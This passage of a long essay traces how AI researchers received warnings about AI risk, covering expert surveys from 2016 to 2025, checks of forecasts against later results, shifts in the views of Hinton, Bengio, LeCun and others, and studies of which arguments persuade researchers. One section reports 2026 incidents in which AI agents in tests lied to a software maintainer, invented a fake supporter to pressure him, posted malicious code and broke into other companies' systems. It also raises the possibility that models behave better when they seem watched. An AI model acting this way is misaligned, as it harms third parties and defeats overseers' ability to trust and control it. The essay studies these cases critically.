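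The people who did not reply are a bigger worry. Grace's team looked up a random 399 of them and found that they averaged 11.1 years in the field and 4,528 citations, compared with 8.6 years and 2,741 citations for those who replied. The team called such differences small. The difference in citations is 65 per cent, though a few very famous people could account for that. More eminent researchers did not give noticeably different dates for HLMI, but the team did not report whether they were more or less worried. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Either the subject was already familiar at these conferences by 2016, or people who found it interesting were more likely to finish the survey.

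The survey also missed most engineers. Its respondents all came from a list of people who had published research papers, and 82 per cent worked in universities. Müller and Bostrom surveyed academics and conference participants, and Etzioni surveyed senior scientists. Someone who built AI products at a company and published nothing had almost no chance of being in any of the three surveys. The only records of such people's opinions are comment threads and blogs.

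### Etzioni's single question

Etzioni criticized the survey figures in Bostrom's book in a September 2016 MIT Technology Review article, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He complained that the book had pooled four different groups, relied on data collected in Greece, and given neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions. Müller and Bostrom's paper does give both, but Etzioni was right about the pooling.

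He turned to the Fellows of the AAAI, an honour for people who have made sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. In March 2016 the association sent 193 of them an anonymous survey on his behalf. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows replied, or 41 per cent. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the four options and the results:

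- In the next 10 years: nobody
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 per cent, or six people
- In more than 25 years: 67.5 per cent, or 54 people
- Never: 25 per cent, or 20 people

Etzioni added the last two figures and wrote that 92.5 per cent of the respondents considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The magazine's subtitle for his article made the stronger claim that few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity.

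Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked people only for a date, not whether they saw a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so the article counted the field's most prominent campaigner on AI risk among the experts who saw no threat on the horizon. Bostrom might well have given the same answer, since he thought the dates in his own survey were too early. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had made a similar point. Its two writers expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to, but they wanted more safety research to begin because they thought the research would take several decades.

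Geoffrey Hinton, one of 44 Fellows who chose to give their names, may be another example. In his 2015 answers to Khatchadourian, he was pessimistic but did not expect AI before 2070. If he answered the poll the same way, he too was among Etzioni's 92.5 per cent.

Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore climate change if its worst effects were more than 25 years off. This was a fair question, which Etzioni's poll did not address. His option "More than 25 years" also covered both 2045 and 2645, so the poll did not distinguish decades from centuries. One Fellow commented "Centuries most likely. But not never", and Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, reports that many would have chosen "several centuries from now". If Etzioni had offered that option and most Fellows had chosen it, he would have had good evidence that senior researchers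 thought the danger too remote to work on.

Dafoe and Russell overstated their case in places. They wrote that the headline could as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, but Fellows who were only unwilling to say "never" had to choose an answer that counted towards that 75 per cent. They also reported that more than half of the most-cited authors in Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome. Fifteen of 29 people would be enough for that majority, and the figure combines catastrophe with outcomes that were only "on balance bad", which could include lasting mass unemployment.

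A quarter of the Fellows in Etzioni's poll said that superintelligence would never come, so they cannot have feared it. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4 per cent of respondents said that there would never be an even chance of HLMI. The gap is partly due to the definitions, since superintelligence is a much higher standard than HLMI, which only requires doing most jobs about as well as a typical person. But the gap also suggests that a substantial group of senior researchers rejected the first step of Bostrom's argument, and that his survey had largely missed them.

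In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but did not withdraw his reading of the poll. His opinion was milder than his article's title. The article lists the potential risk of superintelligence among "valid concerns" about AI, and he told Carmichael that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years. Although Etzioni had not asked how much of a threat AI was either, AI Impacts cites the article under a more accurate title, *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*.

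### Whether researchers were worried

AI researchers were already divided over the risk from intelligent machines in 1972, although Popular Science told its readers in January 2015 that genuine AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Müller and Bostrom found these results in an old article.

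The typical machine learning author of 2016 thought that Russell had identified a real problem, put the chance of disaster at about 5% if HLMI arrived, expected things to go well on the whole, and would rather have worked on something else. "Not worried" is a fair description of that person's priorities but not of their beliefs. On urgency, the four researchers Popular Science relied on were closer to the typical practitioner than the people on Alexander's list were, but the magazine was wrong to suggest that researchers saw no merit in the argument.

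There are no figures for 2015. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) lists the earlier expert surveys by year, and the list goes from 2012–13 straight to 2016. The results before and after 2015 are very similar. The most-cited authors surveyed in 2013 put the probability of existential catastrophe at 8 per cent on average, and the conference authors surveyed in 2016 put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 9 per cent. With the "on balance bad" outcomes included, the totals are 21 and 23 per cent. Unless opinion moved sharply and then moved back, it was probably much the same in 2015.

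The surveys cannot show that two years of headlines changed nobody's mind. One sampled 29 eminent and mostly older scientists, the other sampled younger machine learning authors, and the two defined HLMI differently. A single person moving from 0 to 90 per cent would have raised the 2013 mean from 8 to 11. The averages would look the same if the warnings had alarmed some researchers and irritated others, or if they had alarmed many in a group that had started out less concerned.

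Only a survey of the same people before and after the warnings could distinguish between these possibilities, and nobody ran one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that combined new respondents with a panel, and in 2022 AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey to ask them again. But those people first answered a year and a half after Musk's remark about the demon.

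## How the predictions turned out and who changed their minds

The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would manage 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Ten years later, some of those forecasts can be checked against what happened. They are a good test of how well the field judged timing, because respondents had to give numbers for particular tasks.

### Mathematics came early

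One task was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a yearly mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The 45 people who considered it gave an even chance of success within about 34 years, or by around 2050. For the harder task of proving theorems publishable in the top mathematics journals, 31 people gave an even chance of success within about 43 years, or by 2059.

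The Putnam milestone came about 25 years earlier than forecast. Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. The best human entrant scored 90.

The forecast about theorems is harder to judge, because the survey asked for more than one good proof. The machine had to work "routinely and autonomously", and it had to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. Results from late 2026 meet most of these conditions:

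- Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in analysis. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).
- Three computer scientists published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They had checked and simplified the work.
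- OpenAI's system proved how fast the work of multiplying large tables of numbers must grow with their size. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, and according to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, it is 9/4.

In the first two cases, people posed the question and the machine answered it. The third is closer to what the survey described, because the system had to find the right statement as well as prove it. A strict reader could still say that a machine should choose for itself which theorems are worth proving, but most of what respondents expected in 2059 had happened by 2026.

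Researchers' forecasts were still too cautious after ChatGPT appeared. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues put the same question to a much larger group, who expected AI to need another 22 years to prove publishable theorems and 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one long-standing problem, the invariant subspace problem, three years after the survey. The forecast for the Putnam competition had become much shorter, however, and it was no longer among the tasks that researchers expected to take more than ten years.

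### Laundry came late

Other forecasts erred in the opposite direction. In 2016, respondents predicted that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes shop employee in less than six years. Seven years later, respondents were still forecasting when that would happen. The expected date had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016. The form of the question may explain part of this, because someone who answers "about eight years" in every survey moves the expected date later each time.

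Respondents may have misjudged their own work most. In 2016, those who had studied in North America expected machines to replace truck drivers in about 11 years, surgeons in 41 and AI researchers in 124. In 2023, respondents asked to name one of the last occupations that machines would replace most often chose one in the "computer and mathematical" category, but by 2026 AI had advanced furthest in computing and mathematics.

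None of this amounts to HLMI as these surveys define it, which covers every task, so Ng's "hundreds of years" could still turn out to be right. But anyone who wanted to put off safety research in 2016 had to be nearly certain that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years. Researchers were wrong by 25 years or more about mathematics, a subject close to their own, so their forecasts could not justify that certainty. They also made mistakes in both directions, which supports Shanahan's reply to Ng that people who cannot see far ahead have no grounds for ruling out early dates.

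Ng also claimed in 2015 that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". The results in mathematics do not refute this claim, and LeCun still holds a very similar view.

### Agents that went round the people in their way

The second factual dispute was about what would make a machine work against people. LeCun held that it would do so only if somebody built that drive into it, while Russell held that people obstructing its task would be enough. In 2015 nobody had a machine they could use to test which of them was right.

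In 2026 developers and evaluators disclosed several cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, went about a test in ways nobody wanted. Paul Christiano, who won one of the 2015 safety grants and later helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings, described one case to an audience in Toronto that November. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), an article for Forbes Australia, reports his account. (This Field is a journalist, not the Field who surveyed 111 people in 2025.) During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project. The project's human maintainer was in the way, so the agent lied to him and invented a supporter to pressure him.

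In its own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute said that no harm resulted. It also reran the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

That result counts against Loosemore's view that a machine clever enough to understand people's objections would not go ahead with its plan, because understanding the objection did not stop the attack, at least in this test.

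Other disclosures followed a similar pattern. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined a case in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reviewed four further incidents and judged that its models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those four.

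These cases count against the claim that harmful behaviour has to be designed in, because nobody had given the agents a wish to deceive or break into anything. They support Russell's prediction and Dietterich and Horvitz's milder warning about systems that follow an instruction too literally. They are weaker evidence for Russell's explanation, in which the coffee robot disables its off switch because it has calculated that this improves its chances of success. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people lying to get past an obstacle, so an agent may have copied the behaviour instead of working it out from its goal.

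The incidents also do not show malice or consciousness, but Bostrom's argument required neither. They do not show a takeover, since the agents were trying to complete tests that people had set, and people found out what they had done. The treacherous turn remains unproven too. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. Better training could explain the drop in attacks, but so could a tendency to behave well when somebody seems to be watching.

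LeCun offered Fortune the simpler explanation that the rogue agents came from leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments in which engineers test software (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). He is partly right, since Anthropic traced its four incidents to a configuration mistake that had left the models connected to the internet. A leak explains how an agent reached someone else's computer, but not why it attacked once it was there. The leaks also weaken LeCun's 2016 argument that disaster would take many stupid engineering mistakes at once, because more than one leading company failed to contain its agents in the same summer.

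### Hinton's date moved, his reason did not

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (Metz, 2023), he said he used to think machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. In *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech he helped build* (Heaven, 2023), he explained that a large language model has far fewer connections than a human brain but knows far more than any one person, so its way of learning might be better than the brain's. He also said that many copies of a model can learn different things at the same time and instantly share everything they learn, which people cannot do.

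Both reasons concern what AI systems could do in 2023. His doubts about control were older, and he had described them to Khatchadourian in 2015. In Toronto in November 2026 he made nearly the same argument. He said that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones, and he compared human supervision of AI to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

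Hinton's view of what should be done about the risk had changed a great deal. In 2015 he had carried on with his research, but in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists who called for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*. A few weeks later he suggested that humanity might prove to have been better off without the technology. He also warned of a large incident within about a year, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems, according to Booth (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*.

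In *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, Kennedy (2026) asked Hinton whether AI might really exterminate people. Hinton saw "a significant chance of that", but thought people could still do a lot to prevent it. He said a superintelligent system could easily get rid of people if it saw them as an obstacle to its goals. This is the danger Bostrom described, whereas in 2015 Hinton had stressed one involving governments. He wanted development to slow down, and he was not convinced by Anthropic's argument for pressing on in case China got there first.

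Field reports that Hinton also told the Toronto audience that he and his peers had assumed, throughout his career, that it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. That conflicts with what he told Bostrom at the Royal Society in 2015, when he put himself in the camp that was "hopeless". In Toronto he may have been thinking of earlier decades. Khatchadourian wrote down the 2015 remark at the time, so it is better evidence of what Hinton believed then, and it means he changed his mind less than it sounds.

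Christiano was more specific than Hinton, telling the same audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His forecast deserves as much caution as Ng's forecast of centuries, because researchers' earlier forecasts were badly wrong in both directions.

### Bengio and the intelligence explosion

Bengio's views changed more. In 2015 he had worried that fear-mongering might harm his field. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. That July he told a US Senate committee that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He was alarmed because nobody yet knew how to make such a system safe.

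Bengio says ChatGPT changed his mind. In later interviews, he said he had come across the arguments about risk years before and had looked away, partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. This unusually frank admission supports Russell's suspicion that some of his colleagues were being defensive. But Bengio was speaking from memory, and people who have changed their minds often judge their former selves harshly. His objections in 2016 were reasonable descriptions of the technology of the time.

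One of them was his answer to the question about self-improving AI, that "it's not how AI is built these days". In September 2026 he and Hinton joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, and they urged governments to act (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). The two statements can be reconciled. His objection in 2016 was that learning systems did not design other learning systems, and it no longer applies once AI systems do a share of the research, as the 2026 warning describes. Whether automated research would produce an explosion still depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

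### LeCun, Ng and Jordan

Speaking in Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not intelligent enough to control humanity, according to the journalist 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He expects AI to advance gradually in many fields, so that no all-powerful system can suddenly appear. He also said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

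He said most of this in 2014 and 2015. He still expects gradual progress and trusts ordinary engineering to deal with the dangers. But he now concedes that mathematics and software are exceptions to his claim that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. Those are large exceptions, since Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines that can do the work of an AI researcher, and much of that work is mathematics and software.

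His tone has also hardened. In 2014 he told a Reddit user that people had to take existential risk from AI "very seriously". The headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that he no longer thinks so. He has not explained why a distant problem deserves less thought now than it did then. This may be because the proposals he was responding to have changed. In 2014 the question was whether a small research effort was worth the time, and by 2026 he was arguing against people who wanted to slow the whole field down.

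LeCun has left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to build "world models" at his own start-up, because he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He wants machines that understand their surroundings and predict what will happen next. If he is right about language models, human-level AI may be further away than Hinton thinks. But the coffee robot in the argument about goals needs this kind of understanding, which Brooks thought in 2014 that nobody knew how to build. The argument would therefore apply more directly to LeCun's machines than to language models.

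Ng has also kept his position, though his reasons have changed. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were encouraging the fear of extinction because they wanted regulation that would burden their open-source competitors. He could be correct about this even if the danger is real. In a 2025 talk to start-up founders he called AGI overhyped and said that for a long time there would be many things that people could do and AI could not. This prediction is harder to prove wrong than the one he made in 2015, because "a long time" is vaguer than "hundreds of years".

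Michael Jordan has changed his view the least. In 2014 he treated the singularity as enjoyable science fiction. In October 2026 he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence was "a science-fiction term", though he disagreed with the interviewer that the idea was absurd. He thought the idea did harm once it dominated public debate. He blamed young people at the AI companies, many of whom, he said, are not really engineers and have never built products for ordinary customers.

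Practitioners made the same complaint about Musk and Hawking in 2015, and Jordan now makes it about people inside the laboratories. The complaint may be fair to some of them, but it does not apply to Hinton or Bengio, who developed much of the technology, or to Christiano.

### Better arguments or better machines

New systems seem to have changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds more than new arguments did. Both men dated the change to the arrival of powerful language models. Russell's argument about goals had been in print since 2014, and neither Hinton nor Bengio named a later argument that had persuaded him. Hinton had accepted the main point about control years earlier.

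The systems alone were not enough to change minds, however. LeCun and Jordan saw the same models and drew different conclusions. Someone who had never heard of the control problem might have looked at ChatGPT and worried only about jobs. The arguments of 2014 may have had their effect later, by helping people who were startled by the technology understand why it might be dangerous.

Surveys of the wider field show a similar shift in dates but not in the estimated danger.

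| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do all occupations | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Society should give safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, but they did not come to see it as more dangerous. The expected date of HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then another 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT came out. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent between 2022 and 2023. A separate survey in 2019 had found a median of only 2 per cent.

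By contrast, nearly all of the increase in support for safety research came between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT cannot have caused it. The share of respondents who called the problem in Russell's argument very important or one of the most important in the field also rose, from 39 per cent in 2016 to 54 per cent in 2023, and the share who thought it harder than other problems in AI rose from 33 to 57 per cent. Persuasion may have contributed more to these changes than to the change in dates, but nobody asked respondents for their reasons. Other possible causes are that safety had become an established speciality with jobs and funding, and that AI systems were already far more capable in 2022 than in 2016.

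In 2023, respondents still did not generally think that work on Russell's problem was more valuable than work on other problems.

The extinction figures need as much caution as they did in 2016. In 2023, one group of respondents gave a median chance of 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Another group, asked only about cases where this happened because people could not control AI, gave 10 per cent. The second possibility is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Respondents also disagreed about the pace of AI progress. About 35 per cent would have felt most optimistic if it slowed down, and 38 per cent if it sped up.

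The attitude that Popular Science had reported in 2015 was also still common. In 2023, 55 per cent of those who answered thought people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many researchers evidently saw some chance of catastrophe themselves but thought other people worried about it for the wrong reasons.

The 2023 survey closed that October, about two years before the Putnam result and nearly three years before the incidents with agents, so it cannot show how researchers responded to either. A much smaller 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also came before the incidents and found researchers still divided.

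## Which ways of putting the argument persuaded practitioners

Practitioners encountered the warnings of 2014 and 2015 framed in five main ways. The table's last column rates how well the surviving evidence supports each listed response.

| Framing | Main speakers | Request to engineers | Typical response | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demons and extinction | Musk, Hawking | Be worried; no particular technical work | Jokes, irritation, reassurance | Fair for prominent researchers, weak for everyone else |
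| Philosophical case for superintelligence | Bostrom, MIRI | Solve the control problem before anyone builds such a machine | "Too early" or "too speculative", with some serious technical objections | Fair for prominent critics, weak for everyone else |
| Nuclear physics analogy | Russell | Start now, because a breakthrough can come overnight | Few recorded replies | Very weak |
| Misspecified goals | Russell, Omohundro | Treat the choice of a machine's goal as part of AI research | A real problem, but less urgent than others | Fairly strong, from surveys that began in 2016 |
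| Robustness research | Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman | Take up defined research problems | Signatures and grant applications | Strong for cooperation, weak for any change of belief |

The responses get friendlier towards the bottom of the table, but the wording may not be the reason, because the speakers and their requests also change. Towards the bottom, the speakers are colleagues rather than celebrities, and they ask practitioners to choose a research topic rather than to avert extinction. The responses are also hard to compare. A joke to a reporter shows what somebody thought of a remark, but a laboratory may apply for a grant only because it needs money.

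Interviews that Martin Ford published in 2018 suggest that researchers' answers may have depended on which version of the argument they were discussing. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* collects some of them. Bengio, discussing Musk's and Hawking's warnings, called such scenarios "not realistic", though he thought it fine for some people to study them. Hassabis, discussing Bostrom's technical questions, wanted "a lot more research". LeCun brought up the Terminator himself and said that the desire to take over the world was correlated with testosterone, not intelligence. But the three men may simply have disagreed, and the quotations don't show how each would have answered the others' questions.

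### The same passage six years apart

AI Impacts asked machine learning authors about one of the five framings, Russell's passage on misspecified goals, in 2016 and again in the summer of 2022. The argument and the person making it were the same both times, so neither can explain why the answers changed.

| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% |
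| Work on it is less valuable than work on other AI problems | 63% | 40% |
| Work on it is more valuable than work on other AI problems | 8% | 27% |
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is likely or quite likely to be right | 29% | 33% |

AI Impacts closed its survey almost four months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT cannot explain the change. However, the respondents were mostly different people from those who answered the earlier survey.

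The last row is useful because both sets of answers reflect the same technical progress. Support for the intelligence explosion rose by only four points, when it should also have risen sharply if better machines made researchers more receptive to every argument about AI risk. The questions used different scales, but the contrast suggests that an argument's content matters as well as when people hear it.

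By October 2023 the public was using ChatGPT, and Hinton and Bengio had also begun giving warnings. The share of researchers who called Russell's problem very important still went from 58 per cent in 2022 to 54 per cent in 2023, even though respondents now expected human-level AI much earlier. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, so the small fall may only reflect a different mix of people. But if impressive machines or eminent speakers were enough to change opinion, the share should have risen noticeably.

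### Ninety-seven conversations

Surveys record people's opinions but not how they reached them. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. All but five had submitted papers to NIPS (by then renamed NeurIPS) or ICML the year before. Gates's invitations mentioned the benefits and risks of AI but not AI safety, so they were less likely to put off people who found that subject silly.

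Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people and not run out of money. Engineers find it hard to turn instructions like these into something a machine can optimise. Gates then asked whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether this was dangerous.

Of the 95 who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. Some may have changed their minds as they talked. Others may have accepted that a system could depart from its designers' intentions but rejected the claim that this would do much harm.

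Many of the objections resembled LeCun's. Researchers said that engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of development, catch mistakes in testing, or write a better objective. Some said that people have alignment problems too, or that alignment need not be perfect. Gates had talked to the researchers privately and at length, without alarming language or press coverage, so these objections can't all be reactions to bad publicity.

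The interviews also show why a specific request might help. Of the 55 people who told Gates whether they would work on the problem, 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Some of the others wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems. Ng had made a similar complaint in 2015, and "Concrete Problems" was an attempt to answer it. The figure of 13 out of 55 is probably an overestimate of interest, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected the arguments.

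Five or six months later, 51 per cent of the participants who were followed up reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent reported doing something new at work as a result. That is a lot for an hour's conversation, but these were self-reports to the person who had interviewed them, and a lasting effect did not necessarily mean more worry. Gates had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds that year without the interview.

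### Eight texts

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns then had about 28 randomly selected conference authors read or watch eight pieces. Participants scored each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, on how AI systems can behave in new ways once they become large enough came first. Gates's own talk about the interviews came second. Two pieces that effective altruists admired came last: an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why deep learning could make alignment hard, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has funded much of the research on AI safety.

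The participants' comments partly explain this order. Several wanted to hear from AI researchers, and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or extinction. They asked for realism and evidence where they saw speculation. Practitioners had made much the same criticisms of Bostrom and Musk.

"Of Myths and Moonshine", Russell's contribution to the 2014 Edge discussion, came fifth and was the only piece from the period of the warnings. It contains the passage on goals that AI Impacts used, but it also tells the story of Rutherford and Szilard, so its score doesn't show whether readers were responding to the argument about goals or to the nuclear analogy. Its rank is also uncertain, because everybody received the pieces in the same order, with Russell's in the first group, when the subject was newest to them. Even the difference between first and second place, with average liking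 scores of 5.7 and 5.4, was small enough to be chance.

Readers who discussed *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* on the forum LessWrong had a more basic objection, that researchers may have liked Steinhardt's posts because they contained little to disagree with, and that an essay on some other subject might have done even better. The posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. Gates and Burns did not ask whether any of the pieces changed a reader's mind.

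Another reader suspected that people find a sentence insightful when it comes from somebody respected but "speculative" when it comes from a stranger, and wanted to repeat the study with the authors' names swapped. That would be a good test of the complaint about outsiders. Gates agreed that status probably mattered, but Gates's own talk came second even though Gates was not an AI researcher. However, the talk reported the views of AI researchers, and participants knew that Gates was running the study and had not yet paid them.

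One LessWrong reader was alarmed by the attempt to study which arguments people find convincing, and wrote that if the arguments' strength did not depend on their being true, "we should burn them with fire". The worry is reasonable, because such a study would be equally useful to somebody promoting a false alarm. Another commenter, Kaj, replied that introducing a topic gently is honest as long as everything said is true.

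### A randomised test

Field did measure changes of opinion. His survey, published in 2025, randomly gave each participant one of four short readings:

- an excerpt from Russell's "Myths and Moonshine";
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning that deals mainly with other technologies;
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid story set in the near future;
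- a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison.

Before and after the reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Field had drawn these statements from 42 of Gates's interviews. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four readings had similar effects. Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing, so they could find a text convincing without changing their opinions.

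Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A test that small could easily miss a modest effect, and people seldom change their view of their own field after five minutes of reading. Some comments suggest why dramatic writing can fail with this audience. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to predicting the future by extending a graph.

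Field emphasized vocabulary more. He asked participants how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. The figures below show the share who had never heard of each idea or had only heard its name.

| AI safety | | Machine learning | |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | Logistic regression | 2% |
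| Instrumental convergence | 63% | Markov random fields | 41% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |

Coherent extrapolated volition is the idea that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Field writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent of participants had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results show that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well and about 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. Four in ten participants were also vague about some terms from machine learning itself, so it is common not to know a specialist's term.

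People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. People can also follow the arguments without knowing the terminology. In Gates's interviews, 30 of the 55 people who accepted the argument about designers' intentions had never heard of AI alignment, and those who had heard of it were only somewhat more likely to agree. Explaining the concepts may help, as Field recommends, but unfamiliarity with them does not explain most of the disagreement.

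### An audience at Harvard

A talk can have a larger effect, at least for an evening. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI might cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then raised counterarguments with him for 35 minutes, and after that the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

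The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who rated their exposure as "expert level", none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

These ten were not necessarily AI experts, since the question was about how much they had heard or read of the arguments. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and even before the talk they gave far higher estimates than AI researchers do. Some may also have felt obliged to agree with the speaker. But the pattern is plausible for practitioners too. People who have already weighed an argument have less reason to change their minds when they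 hear it again, and in 2015 this was true of Ng and Etzioni, who had both been on the Asilomar panel.

The Harvard results also fit poorly with Field's explanation. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave roughly the same estimates as people who hardly knew them.

### Status, money and belonging

Sociologists and critics of AI safety have looked to the community making the argument to explain how it was received. Until quite recently most academics thought this community "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A better explanation of the coffee robot would not remove suspicion of the people giving it.

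The AI safety community did little to reach academics through the conferences where they published. Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at the usual machine learning conferences. They told him that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. A researcher who trusted only conference papers might therefore never have seen the argument in a form they would take seriously.

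Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. It grew from the early 2000s around effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. They found that members sustain it through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a technology company and spends her spare time on the community's forums. Such a student would find friends and a career as well as the argument, so it would be hard to say how much the book alone had persuaded her.

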